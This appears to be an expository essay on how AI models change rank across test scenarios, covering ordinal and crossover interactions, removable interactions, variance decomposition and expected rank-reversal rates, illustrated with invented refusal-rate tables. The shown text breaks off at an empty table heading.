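# Ordinal and crossover interactions: when AI models change rank from one scenario to another

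## Models, scenarios and the question inherited from personality psychology

A model-by-scenario interaction is the part of an AI model's score on a test that can't be predicted from the model's average score and the test's average difficulty. For example, a model may do better on one kind of test than its general performance and other models' scores on that test would suggest. Ordinal interactions change the size of the gaps between models but not their order. Crossover interactions reverse the order of at least two models, so which model is better depends on the test.

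The table below shows invented scores for three models. Each score is the percentage of trials in which the model behaved as desired, by refusing a harmful request, correcting a false premise in a question, or staying within its instructions during a task that used software tools.

| | Harmful requests | False-premise questions | Agent tasks | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 66 | 79 | 80 |
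| Model B | 88 | 71 | 51 | 70 |
| Model C | 72 | 58 | 50 | 60 |
| Scenario average | 85 | 65 | 60 | 70 |

Model A beats model B by 7 points on harmful requests and by 28 on agent tasks, but B leads by 5 on false-premise questions. A buyer who had tested the models only on harmful requests would have picked A, and could not have known from that result that A was also better on agent tasks but worse on false-premise questions.

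### How a score splits into parts

Statisticians treat each score in such a table as a sum:

score = grand mean + main effect of model + main effect of scenario + interaction + error

The grand mean is 70 and Model A's average is 80, so A's main effect is +10. False-premise questions average 65, so their main effect is −5. Together, these figures predict that A will score 75 on false-premise questions. Its actual score is 66, which leaves a remainder of −9. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, a review of the same design in psychology, calculates this remainder as the cell score minus the row mean minus the column mean plus the grand mean, which here is 66 − 80 − 65 + 70 = −9. Model B's remainder on the same questions is +6. The main effects alone would put A 10 points ahead of B, but the remainders shift the comparison by 15 points in B's favour, so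 A ends up 5 points behind.

That −9 is still a mixture of interaction and error. If A's 66 comes from 100 prompts, its standard error is nearly 5 points, as large as B's lead. A tester can't separate interaction from error with only one number per cell, and needs a second batch of prompts of the same kind to see how much of the −9 recurs. The part that recurs is interaction, and the rest is error. Funder (2009) raised this difficulty about people in *Persons, behaviors and situations*. A person's pattern across situations is a residual, the variation left after accounting for general dispositions, and he thought this was probably why replicable interactions between persons and situations were so hard to find.

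The main effect of scenario can't change the models' ranking, because it adds the same amount to every model's score in a column. This is easy to forget, because the effect is often the most striking thing in a table. Between harmful requests and agent tasks, A falls by 16 points, B by 37 and C by 22, but their order stays the same. A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, points out that nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. The chapter calls this relative consistency, as opposed to absolute consistency. So a finding that models behave much worse as agents than in conversation is about the column averages, and is not on its own evidence that any two models have changed places.

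### What counts as one kind of scenario

A scenario is one test situation, such as a prompt, a conversation or an agent task. Each column of the table is a scenario family, a set of scenarios of one kind, and how researchers define a kind affects the size of the interaction. Suppose model A does badly on false-premise questions about medicine and well on those about history. If both subjects share a column, this difference counts as scatter within the cell and goes into the error term, but if each has its own column, it counts as interaction.

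A family of scenarios can be so narrow that its score, though very repeatable, applies to little else, as with fifty rewordings of a single request. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, made a similar complaint about older research on people, which had mostly defined situations by place and activity, such as woodworking, arithmetic tests or the dining hall. Even a highly stable difference between two children at woodworking would apply to few other situations. They wanted to group situations by psychological features, which recur in many places. For a study at a summer camp, researchers asked children and staff to describe children they knew and collected the conditions people attached to their descriptions ("when someone teases him about his glasses"). Two features came up repeatedly: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether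 it involved another child or an adult. The researchers used these features to choose five situations to observe, including a peer's teasing and an adult's praise, which can happen both at woodworking and in the dining hall.

Families of AI tests mostly follow the older practice of grouping scenarios by activity. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected records of 80 models working as agents from 21 public benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into 12 tasks, such as dialogue, tool use and software engineering. A family based on features of the situation, such as "the user presses for a particular answer" or "the quickest route to the goal breaks a rule", could draw scenarios from all 12 tasks.

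Families can also be split too finely. Funder's example is Mary, who is dominant at work but gives way at home, though about dinner and not about money. Each refinement predicts her behaviour a little better but explains it less. At the limit, every prompt is its own family, and we can predict only that a model will do on a prompt what it did on that prompt before. A family of any breadth can also be uninformative if it doesn't distinguish between models. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, gives the example of ceremonial events, where the demands on behaviour can be so strong that everyone acts alike and personal dispositions hardly matter. If every model refuses 99% of some set of crude requests, that set gives no meaningful ranking for another family to preserve or reverse.

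### How psychology reached the same table

With people in the rows and situations in the columns, this is the table personality psychologists have argued over for most of a century. According to Mischel and Shoda, researchers considered people consistent in, say, friendliness if they kept roughly the same rank order from one situation to the next. They measured this by correlating behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another, across people. The results were discouraging from the start. In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb compared daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time a boy talked at table and how much he worked or played alone. According to *Integrative Science of the Person*, a later review, he was shocked to find an average correlation of about 0.14.

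In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel used such findings to attack the idea of broad personality traits. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, the most that researchers generally found. The passage, which Funder reprints, concerns only how well a trait score from a questionnaire predicts behaviour measured by some other means. The better-known version of the claim, given in the W. W. Norton chapter, also covers the correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, and puts the ceiling at 0.30 or at most 0.40. (The higher figure is Richard Nisbett's 1980 revision.) For AI models too, how a model answers a questionnaire about itself is a separate question from whether its rank on harmful requests carries over to agent tasks. Only the second question bears on the table above.

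Defenders of traits argued that a correlation of 0.30 is not small. Funder notes that correlations in this range allow correct two-way predictions 65 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. He and Daniel Ozer had also re-examined well-known experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, and found effects equivalent to correlations of about 0.40 or less. If 0.40 is too weak for personality to matter, it is also too weak for situations to matter. This seems a good defence of traits, but learning that situations also have modest effects doesn't much help someone choosing between two models, who wants to know whether their order in one scenario will hold in the next.

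In the early 1960s, Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt were at the University of Illinois, where their colleague Lee Cronbach was working on the reliability of tests. In that work, a person-by-item interaction was measurement error that the test-maker should get rid of. Endler and Hunt saw that the same calculation, with situations in place of test items, would measure how far people differ in what affects them. Their situation-response inventories asked people how anxious they would be in specific circumstances, such as setting off on a long car journey, speaking before a large group or receiving a summons from the police. Lakey reports that, over 22 samples, the interaction between person and situation accounted for 17% of the variance in anxiety, persons for 8% and situations for 7%.

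Endler and Hunt's shares and Mischel's ceiling seem to reflect the same fact. People rank similarly in two situations only to the extent that the person effect is large relative to the interaction and the error. Ignoring error, 8% for persons and 17% for the interaction give an expected correlation between situations of 8/(8 + 17), or 0.32. Including error would lower it.

The shares of variance differ widely depending on what is measured. In the studies Lakey reviews, the interaction accounts for 62% of the variance in how supportive people find their friends and relatives. In a two-player war game with objective scoring, the player's own skill accounted for 63% of the variance, and the pairing of player and teammate for 35%. There is no standard human figure to apply to AI models, even as a first guess.

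Variance shares also drew criticism. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) starts from the apparent oddity that the inventory had a reliability of 0.95 although persons accounted for only 5% of its variance. The figures are compatible because the reliability describes a person's average over all the items, while the 5% describes a single answer. Seymour Epstein's main argument in defence of traits was that averaging can reveal a weak signal. The article objects to including variance from situations in the total used to calculate the persons' share. For rankings the objection is sound because, as explained above, differences between column averages never reorder anyone. The relevant comparison is between the person effect and the interaction, and in Endler and Hunt's data the interaction was about twice as large.

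Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi (1981) also objected, in *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness*, that variance components don't clarify what the interactions consist of. They said researchers should identify the particular features of persons and situations involved. A 17% share of the variance doesn't show whether people changed rank or only the gaps between them changed.

Krahé concluded that neither side of the controversy could claim victory. Mischel himself went on to study stable patterns of the form "if teased, then aggressive; if praised, then not". A recent tutorial, *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, starts from a broad consensus that person and situation are both essential, and treats integrating the two and their interactions as a problem of method.

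Researchers have begun to ask the old question about language models. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, phrases it as "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" and answers it by correlating the rank orders in each pair of five contexts and averaging over the pairs. Zhao and colleagues adopted both the question and Mischel's figure of 0.30. For each of 318 features of agent behaviour, such as how often a model states a plan or writes "we", they correlated the models' scores on every pair of tasks that had enough models in common, and kept the feature if the average correlation reached 0.30. Of the 179 features that were reproducible for the same model on the same task, 118 passed. The other 61, about a third, were repeatable within a task but did not carry over well enough to other tasks. The threshold was deliberately low, since it required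 AI models to be only as consistent as people typically are, and the history above is largely about how inconsistent people are. Most of these features also concern working style, so the result provides little evidence about refusals or honesty.

### Where models are unlike people

Psychologists can recruit hundreds of people, but in AI testing 80 models is a large sample and ten is more usual. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.30 between two scenario families has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.78. With 80, the interval is from about 0.09 to 0.49. A psychologist usually studies a sample to learn about people in general, whereas someone choosing a model often cares about only three particular models. To them, whether those three keep their order across scenarios matters more than the correlation over all models.

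The models in the rows are also less independent of one another than strangers are. Developers train models on overlapping text, release one model in several sizes, and train some models on the output of others. Ten models may therefore provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, though it is hard to say how much smaller. If the scores of closely related models rise and fall together, a table of them may show steadier ranks, or larger reversals, than a table of unrelated models would.

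Models also change, often while keeping nearly the same name. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models state plans more often (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and use cooperative words like "we", "you" and "please" much less often (−0.68). People change over the years too, but models are replaced every few months. A ranking of models therefore needs a date and exact version numbers. It also needs a description of the surrounding software, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the program that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools. Zhao and colleagues had to estimate and subtract the effects of 50 such programs before they could compare the models.

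Models are far better subjects than people for repeated testing. At the summer camp, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks, but could record his reaction to teasing only when somebody happened to tease him. A tester can give the same model the same scenario a thousand times, with no boredom and no memory of earlier trials unless the tester supplies one. The tester can therefore reduce run-to-run error as far as the budget allows, which no researcher has been able to do with people. But a thousand runs of one prompt measure the model's behaviour only on that prompt. To learn about its behaviour across the family of scenarios, the tester has to write more prompts.

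## Ordinal and crossover interactions defined

Suppose models A and B are each scored on two scenario families. The gap between them is d₁ = A₁ − B₁ in the first family and d₂ = A₂ − B₂ in the second. If the gaps are equal, there is no interaction. If they differ but have the same sign, the interaction is ordinal, and if they have opposite signs, it is a crossover. A gap of exactly zero is a tie, which fits neither the ordinal nor the crossover definition.

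We can also use d₁ and d₂ to work out how large an interaction must be before two models change rank. The average of the gaps, (d₁ + d₂)/2, is the difference between the models' averages. Half the difference between the gaps, (d₁ − d₂)/2, measures the interaction. Squaring both and subtracting the second from the first leaves d₁d₂, which is negative only when the gaps have different signs. So two models change rank exactly when the interaction is larger, in absolute value, than the difference between their averages. The further apart the averages are, the larger the interaction must be, so even a strong interaction can leave the ranking unchanged.

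With more than two models, the definition applies to each pair. In the invented table above, A and B cross, but A leads C by 23, 8 and 29 points and B leads C by 16, 13 and 1, so only one of the three pairs reverses. Ten models make 45 pairs and five scenario families make ten pairs of families, which gives 450 chances for a reversal. Strictly, a single reversal makes the interaction in the whole table a crossover, but the label conveys very little about a table that size. Naming or counting the pairs that reverse is better.

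### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures how often three models refuse harmful requests. Some requests are plain and others come disguised as part of a story.

| Refusals (%) | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 80 |
| Model B | 95 | 60 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 |

Model A leads model B by 3 points on plain requests and by 20 on disguised ones, which is an ordinal interaction. A leads model C by 8 points on plain requests but trails it by 5 on disguised ones, which is a crossover interaction. B and C also cross, since B leads by 5 points on plain requests and trails by 25 on disguised ones. The ranking therefore changes from A, B, C on plain requests to C, A, B on disguised ones.

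Whether disguise hurts B more than A depends on the choice of scale. In percentage points it does, since B loses 35 and A only 18. On a log-odds scale, the interaction almost vanishes. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of failures to refuse. They are 49 for A and 19 for B on plain requests, and 4 and 1.5 on disguised ones. Taking logarithms, A leads by 0.95 on plain requests and by 0.98 on disguised ones. If failure rates are compared as ratios, A's advantage shrinks, because B fails 2.5 times as often as A on plain requests (5% against 2%) but only twice as often on disguised ones (40% against 20%). A's lead therefore grows, stays about the same or shrinks depending on the scale, but all three scales put the four scores in the same order.

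The crossover between A and C is more robust because A is ahead on plain requests and C on disguised ones, however the tester expresses the refusal rates. In log-odds, A leads by 1.69 on plain requests and trails by 0.35 on disguised ones. C fails five times as often as A on plain requests and three-quarters as often on disguised ones.

### Removable interactions

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why the two cases differ. He invented a memory experiment in which people in two conditions recalled material after 5 seconds or after 20. Recall fell over time in both conditions but fell further in the second, so a psychologist might conclude that people in that condition forgot faster. Loftus objected that psychologists care about the probability of a correct answer only as a sign of something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored information. He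 drew four possible curves linking quality to probability. With two of them, quality declined faster in the second condition. With the third it declined equally fast in both, and with the fourth it declined faster in the first. The first condition was better and memory worsened with time under all four curves, so only the comparison of forgetting rates depended on the curve.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving rescaling makes it vanish, meaning any rule f that gives a higher new value to a higher old one. For two models and two scenarios, it is easy to prove which interactions are removable. On the new scale the interaction vanishes if the gaps are equal:

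f(A₁) − f(B₁) = f(A₂) − f(B₂)

If A leads in scenario 1 and B leads in scenario 2, the equation f(A₁) − f(B₁) = f(A₂) − f(B₂) can't hold for any f, because the left side is positive and the right side is negative. Rearranging it gives f(A₁) − f(A₂) = f(B₁) − f(B₂), which fails for the same reason if A does better in scenario 1 than in scenario 2 and B does better in scenario 2 than in scenario 1.

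Now suppose that neither kind of reversal occurs, the models don't tie in either scenario, and neither model scores the same in both. Say A leads in both scenarios and both models do better in scenario 1. Then A₁ is the highest of the four scores, B₂ is the lowest, and the other two lie between them. We can replace B₂ with 0, the middle two with 1 and 2 in their existing order, and A₁ with 3. Because 3 + 0 = 1 + 2, A's lead is now the same in both scenarios, so the interaction is gone. (If the middle two scores are equal, the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 work.) In the worked example, the scores 60, 80, 95 and 98 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and A leads by 1 on both kinds of request.

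A tester who knows something about the curve can sometimes conclude more. Loftus showed that if each further unit of the underlying tendency adds less to the score than the one before, a gap that widens towards high scores reflects a real interaction in the tendency, but a gap that narrows may not. The gap between A and B narrows. However, refusal rates have to flatten near both 0% and 100%, which suggests an S-shaped curve, and when the exact form of that curve is unknown, only crossovers can safely be read as interactions in the underlying tendency.

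Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restated the argument because they suspected that psychologists had forgotten it. In their everyday example, driving 100 km at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving it at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14, so the same increase in speed saves different amounts of time. They found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. They also surveyed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

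Wagenmakers and colleagues doubted that there is a single right scale, since a psychological process may rest on neural activity, which has its own scales. They also warned against favoring log-odds just because a pattern looks simple there. So the near-equality of 0.95 and 0.98 doesn't show that disguise affects A and B equally, and the gaps of 3 and 20 don't show that it affects B more.

One of their reviewers pointed out that, whatever the scale, it is useful to know that older people forget more over a week than younger people. They agreed, and said the problem arises only when someone extends the claim to the process behind the data. I think the same distinction applies to AI models. If 10,000 disguised harmful requests arrive, B will comply with about 4,000 and A with about 2,000, and anyone dealing with the consequences can ignore the argument about scales. But the argument does count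 against a researcher's claim that B is especially vulnerable to disguise.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, showed that the difficulty remains even when the score is exactly what the researcher wants to measure. They imagined runners who learn of a race a week or three months ahead and run it alone or with a friend. Having a friend adds one training run a week in both groups. With a week's notice, runners go from two runs to three, which cuts their race time from 30 minutes to 25. With three months' notice, they go from four runs to five, which cuts it from 23 minutes to 22. The interaction in minutes is real, but it comes from diminishing returns to training, not from friends motivating one group more than the other. Similarly, B's larger fall could come from a small, constant difference between A and B that affects the score more at the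 difficulty level of disguised requests.

### Larger tables

With three or more models and three or more scenario families, an interaction can be nonremovable although nothing changes order. Loftus gave an example, here with his two factors as models and families and his probabilities as percentages:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Model Q | 45 | 50 | 65 |
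| Model P | 10 | 35 | 55 |

R beats Q and Q beats P in every family, and every model does best in family 3 and worst in family 1. If an order-preserving rescaling could remove the interaction, each new score would be the sum of a value for the model (r, q or p) and a value for the family (x₁, x₂ or x₃). R's 70 in family 2 is higher than Q's 65 in family 3, so r + x₂ > q + x₃. Q's 45 in family 1 is higher than P's 35 in family 2, so q + x₁ > p + x₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and x₂ gives r + x₁ > p + x₃, which means R should score higher in family 1 than P does in family 3. But R scores 50 there and P scores 55, so no order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction.

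Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation. It means "ordinal" and "removable" are interchangeable only in the smallest tables. A researcher could have good evidence that three models respond to scenarios in truly different ways, and a buyer could still rank them R, Q, P for every purpose in the table.

### When the scenarios change order and the models don't

The proof above ruled out two kinds of reversal, only one of which concerns the ranking of models. Suppose model A now scores 90 on plain requests and 80 on disguised ones, and model B scores 50 and 60. A leads by 40 points on plain requests and by 20 on disguised ones. But plain requests are easier than disguised ones for A and harder for B. Every order-preserving scale keeps 90 above 80 and 50 below 60, so the interaction is nonremovable even though the models keep their rank.

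On a graph with the two kinds of request along the bottom and a line for each model, the lines don't touch. If the models go along the bottom and each kind of request has a line, the lines cross. Loftus counted an interaction as a crossover if the lines meet on either graph, and Wagenmakers and colleagues followed him. That was reasonable for finding out whether an interaction would survive a change of scale, which was their purpose, but only the first graph matters for ranking models.

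Garcia-Marques and colleagues give a rule for telling removable from nonremovable interactions using only the averages. In a two-by-two table, the interaction is nonremovable if it is larger than the smaller of the two main effects, and removable if it is smaller than both. Here the models differ by 30 points on average and the kinds of request by 0. The interaction is half the difference between 40 and 20, which is 10. This is larger than 0, so the interaction can't be removed. The models would change rank only if it were larger than 30.

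Which order matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between the two models should take A in either case. Someone looking for a model's failures on a limited budget should try disguised requests on A and plain ones on B. If a paper reports a "crossover interaction between model and attack", readers should check whether the models or the attacks changed rank before concluding that the safest model depends on the attack.

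### Ties, floors and ceilings

Loftus also counted lines that touch without crossing as a crossover, which the algebra supports. If A and B tie in scenario 1, their gap there is zero on every scale, and no rescaling can make a nonzero gap in scenario 2 match it. Wagenmakers and colleagues put these cases in a separate class, "borderline nonremovable", because the classification depends on the tie being exact. Failing to find a difference between A and B is only weak evidence of an exact tie. In a count of rank reversals, a tie should count as neither a reversal nor a preserved order.

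In tests of refusal, exact ties mostly occur at the ceiling. Suppose two models both refuse all of 200 crude requests, but one refuses 80% of disguised requests and the other refuses 60%. A perfect record over 200 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, so one model could fail ten times as often as the other on crude requests, and the tester can't tell which. The interaction could therefore be ordinal or a crossover. The tester should record the order on crude requests as unknown and write harder ones. Changing the scale won't help, because the odds of refusal at 100% are infinite. The same problem occurs at the floor, when an attack always succeeds against every model.

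For memory experiments, Wagenmakers and colleagues mention a remedy called matching. The experimenter first finds how much study time each person needs to recall half a list after an hour, and then varies the delay. Everyone starts at the same recall rate, away from the floor and ceiling, so any gap that appears later is at least borderline nonremovable. Similarly, a tester could adjust the difficulty of plain requests until each model refuses half, and then add disguise. This would show whether disguise affects one model more than another, but it wouldn't show which model to buy, because the models would face different requests.

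### Crossing along a continuous scale

Some features of a scenario vary by degrees, such as how hard a user presses or how long a conversation lasts. There the tester can ask at what point two models change places. Widaman, Helm and colleagues (2012), in *Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions*, worked this out for straight lines. Let X be the number of times a user repeats a refused request, and let Z be 0 for model F and 1 for model G. Then

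score = B₀ + B₁X + B₂Z + B₃XZ

The gap between G and F is B₂ + B₃X, which is zero at the crossover point:

C = −B₂/B₃

Suppose F refuses 95% of the time at first and loses 2 percentage points with each repetition, while G starts at 85% and loses 1. Then B₂ is −10, B₃ is 1, and the lines cross at C = 10, where both models refuse 75% of the time. Widaman and colleagues call an interaction disordinal if C lies inside the observed range of X, and ordinal if it lies at the edge or beyond. A tester who goes up to 20 repetitions will therefore report a crossover, while one who stops at 5 will report an ordinal interaction between the same two models and recommend F even for conversations with more than 10 repetitions, where G is better. The label should always be reported with the range tested, which should match the range users will actually cover.

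Widaman and colleagues compared two theories about genes and upbringing. In the first, carriers of a risk gene do worse than others in bad environments and no better in good ones, which is an ordinal pattern. The second theory is that carriers are more malleable, so they should do better than others in very good environments. The theories predict the same slopes and differ only in where the lines cross. In data on the social skills of 438 participants in a study of child care, the lines crossed near the average environment, which favoured the second theory.

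The method assumes that the relationships are linear, that equal steps on each scale mean equal amounts, and that the data cover the full range of X. The first two assumptions fit refusal rates poorly. If F's rate kept falling by 2 points per repetition, it would drop below zero after 48 repetitions. Rescaling the scores can't move the true crossing, because equal scores stay equal. But a straight line in percentages is a curve in log-odds, so lines fitted on the two scales may cross in different places.

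Park and Yi (2024), in *A Simple Technique Assessing Ordinal and Disordinal Interaction Effects*, object to judging by the crossover point alone. Because C is an estimate, they compare its whole confidence interval with the observed range. The interval can be very wide because C is a ratio. When two lines are nearly parallel, B₃ is close to zero, and a small change in it changes C greatly. *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (2015) simulated six ways to calculate the interval and found that samples of more than 500 were necessary to locate the crossing usefully. For tests of AI models, 500 responses are inexpensive to collect, though they should come from many different requests. If the interval includes the edge of the range, the tester hasn't yet established whether the interaction is ordinal or crossover. Formal tests for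 a crossover are subject to the same uncertainty about the gaps themselves.

### Graded scores

So far, each response has been either a refusal or a failure to refuse. Many tests instead have a judge grade how harmful each response is, then average the grades. This weakens the guarantee that crossovers survive rescaling, because the guarantee covers rescaling the averages but not the individual grades.

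Suppose the grades run from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, usable instructions, so lower is better. On plain requests, 90% of model D's responses get 0 and 10% get 4. On disguised requests, the split is 80% and 20%. Half of model E's responses get 0 and half get 1 on both kinds of request, because E often gives a vague hint but never more. Suppose a second tester thinks each step up the scale is much worse than the one before, and replaces the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with severities of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27.

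| Average harm (lower is better) | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model D, grades | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model E, grades | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model D, severities | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Model E, severities | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models cross under the original grades, with D safer on plain requests and E safer on disguised ones. Under the second tester's severities, E is safer on both, so the crossover disappears even though the responses stay in the same order. We can't use statistics to choose between the two scales, because they differ on how much worse a full set of instructions is than a hint.

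Pass/fail scores don't have this problem. With only two possible outcomes, any rescaling of single responses stretches and shifts every average by the same rule, so the order of the averages stays the same. Graded scores can therefore be checked by converting them to pass/fail scores at each threshold. On plain requests, 10% of D's responses are at grade 1 or above, against 50% of E's, but 10% of D's are at grade 4, against none of E's. D has the lower share at one threshold and the higher share at another, so the order of their averages depends on the weights given to the grades. If D's share were lower than E's at one or more thresholds and never higher, D would have the lower average on any order-preserving scale that distinguishes all the grades. A crossover in graded scores holds on all such scales if one model meets this condition in one family and the other model meets it in the second.

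Any average over unequal parts has the same weakness. Garcia-Marques and colleagues give a table in which one row holds the scores 16 and 1 and the other holds 4 and 4. The row averages are 8.5 and 4. After taking logarithms to base 2, the first row becomes 4 and 0, the second becomes 2 and 2, and both average 2. If the rows are models and the columns are two prompts in one family, the first model leads clearly on the raw scores but ties on the log scale. So a tester who averages log-odds over prompts may rank two models differently from one who averages refusal rates, even when every response is either a pass or a fail. Any report of a reversal should state the scale and whether scores were rescaled before or after averaging.

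### The same ideas in medicine and plant breeding

Both patterns also appear in other fields, under different names. Instead of comparing models across scenarios, medical researchers compare treatments across groups of patients, and plant breeders compare genotypes across environments, such as fields in different climates.

| Field | Order stays the same | Order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | ordinal | disordinal, crossover |
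| Medicine | quantitative | qualitative |
| Plant breeding | unequal variance between environments | change of rank |

Wagenmakers and colleagues also list "transformable", "model-dependent" and "uninterpretable" as synonyms for "removable", and "order-based", "model-independent" and "interpretable" as synonyms for "nonremovable". In these terms "model" means a theory of how scores arise, so an interaction between AI models can be model-independent, though the phrase is confusing. Loftus calls a crossover "ordinal nonindependence", which sounds like an ordinal interaction but means the opposite. None of these terms specifies whether the models or the scenarios changed order.

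*G x E*, a textbook chapter on plant breeding by Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, describes a classification that Allard and Bradshaw published in 1964. With two genotypes and two environments, one genotype may stay ahead in both while the gap between them changes, or the two may change rank, with or without a change in the size of the gap. The chapter also compares a "racehorse" genotype, which excels in a favourable environment and fails in a stressful one, with a steadier competitor. Breeders then have to decide whether to develop one variety or two.

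For larger trials, Beavis and colleagues split the interaction into a part that comes from unequal variance and a part that comes from imperfect correlation between environments. In one of their examples, the shares are 18% and 82%. They describe the second part as inconsistent ranking, but it can arise even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 50 in one scenario family and 90, 60 and 50 in another. The order and the variance are the same in both families, but the correlation is 0.85, so the whole interaction falls into the second part.

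## From interaction variance to the rate of rank reversal

Studies of AI models usually report an interaction as a significance test or as a share of the variance. Someone choosing between models would rather know how often two of them switch rank from one scenario to another. That rate can be estimated from variance shares if a few assumptions hold, but not from a significance test.

### What a significant interaction establishes

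*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by talking to a caller. The scenarios were 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare human resources department and an IT support desk. For four of the agents, the paper divided the variance in scores among scenario, model, their interaction and the variation between five trials of the same call. It did this for eight metrics, such as task completion, conciseness and turn-taking, in 22 combinations of metric and domain. The interaction was significant in all 22 and made up 4 to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%.

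Bogavelli and colleagues took this to mean that "scenario difficulty is ranked differently across models". Their claim is about the order of the calls, though a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that the agents change order. The significance test doesn't establish either one. With five trials per call, the test statistic is approximately

F = 1 + 5 × interaction variance / residual variance

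This reproduces the published values to within rounding. F compares the interaction only with trial-to-trial noise, not with the differences between models' averages. But two models change rank only if the interaction is larger than the difference between their averages. Running more trials would raise F without changing any model's true score.

Two of the 22 combinations show how little F conveys about rank:

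| Share of variance (%) | Model | Interaction | Residual | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, human resources calls | 73.0 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness, IT support calls | 1.1 | 16.1 | 74.9 | 2.07 |

The F values are almost equal, but the model variance is 16 times the interaction variance in turn-taking and about one-fifteenth of it in conciseness. By the formulas derived below, two agents picked at random would change order between two random calls about 11% of the time in turn-taking and 48% of the time in conciseness.

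The claim about the order of the calls is probably right, but the variance shares are the best evidence for it. If we compare the interaction variance with the scenario variance, the same formulas imply that two agents would disagree 25% to 50% of the time about which of two random calls is harder, depending on the metric.

To show that the agents themselves change order, a tester would have to rank them on each call, with enough trials to tell real swaps from chance. Five trials per call are too few for a pass/fail metric like task completion. With only six possible scores per call, many pairs of agents will tie and others will swap by chance.

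### Unequal spread and imperfect correlation

An interaction between models and scenarios has two possible sources, and only one can change the ranking. Suppose many models have true (error-free) scores in two scenario families. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of these scores in the two families, and let r be the cross-scenario correlation.

Take one model, and let x₁ and x₂ be its distances from the average model in each family. Its main effect is (x₁ + x₂)/2. Subtracting that from x₁ leaves (x₁ − x₂)/2, and subtracting it from x₂ leaves the same amount with the opposite sign. The squares of these two remainders add up to (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Averaging over all models gives

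interaction variance = ½(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

which we can rearrange as

interaction variance = ½(σ₁ − σ₂)² + σ₁σ₂(1 − r)

The geneticist Alan Robertson published this split in 1959. The term ½(σ₁ − σ₂)² comes from unequal spread, and σ₁σ₂(1 − r) comes from imperfect correlation. Beavis and colleagues use a similar split from Muir and colleagues (1992), but its formulas compare pairs of genotypes across environments, so the correlation measures whether two genotypes do well and badly in the same environments. To study how models change rank, we need the correlation between two scenarios, calculated across models.

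Unequal spread alone can't reverse the rank of any two models. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in one family and 80, 50 and 20 in another. The standard deviations are 10 and 30, and the correlation is 1. The interaction variance is ½(10 − 30)² = 200, two-thirds of the model variance of 300, yet the models rank in the same order in both families. This pattern is likely whenever one family is so easy that every model scores near the ceiling.

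Unequal spread and imperfect correlation both contribute to the interaction variance in the earlier table of refusals to plain and disguised requests, where two of the three pairs of models reversed. The standard deviations for the two types of request are 4.0 and 13.2 points, and the correlation between them is −0.33. The interaction variance is 113, with 42 from unequal spread and 71 from imperfect correlation.

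A correlation below 1 is therefore necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. At the end of the previous section, three models kept their order although the correlation was only 0.85. Three models form only three pairs, and all of them may happen to keep their order. For a larger group, we can calculate how many pairs to expect to keep their order and how many to reverse.

### The expected reversal rate

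Assume that the models' true scores in the two families follow a bivariate normal distribution, and pick two models at random. The gap between them in each family has a mean of zero, and the two gaps have the same correlation r as the scores. Divide each gap by its standard deviation. The first becomes u, and the second becomes

ru + √(1 − r²)v

where u and v are independent standard normal variables.

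Now plot the pair of models as a point with coordinates u and v. Because u and v are independent and have the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first gap changes sign across the line u = 0. The second changes sign across another line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines has a cosine of r. The gaps have opposite signs in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges take up 2arccos(r) of the full 2π radians, so

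expected reversal rate = arccos(r)/π

The standard deviations have dropped out, as they should if unequal spread reverses nothing.

When the spreads are equal, r follows directly from the variance components. The variance of scores within a family is then the model variance plus the interaction variance, and the covariance between families is the model variance alone. Therefore

r = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance)

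The next table uses this relation in its second column. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

| Correlation r | Interaction variance ÷ model variance | Expected reversal rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
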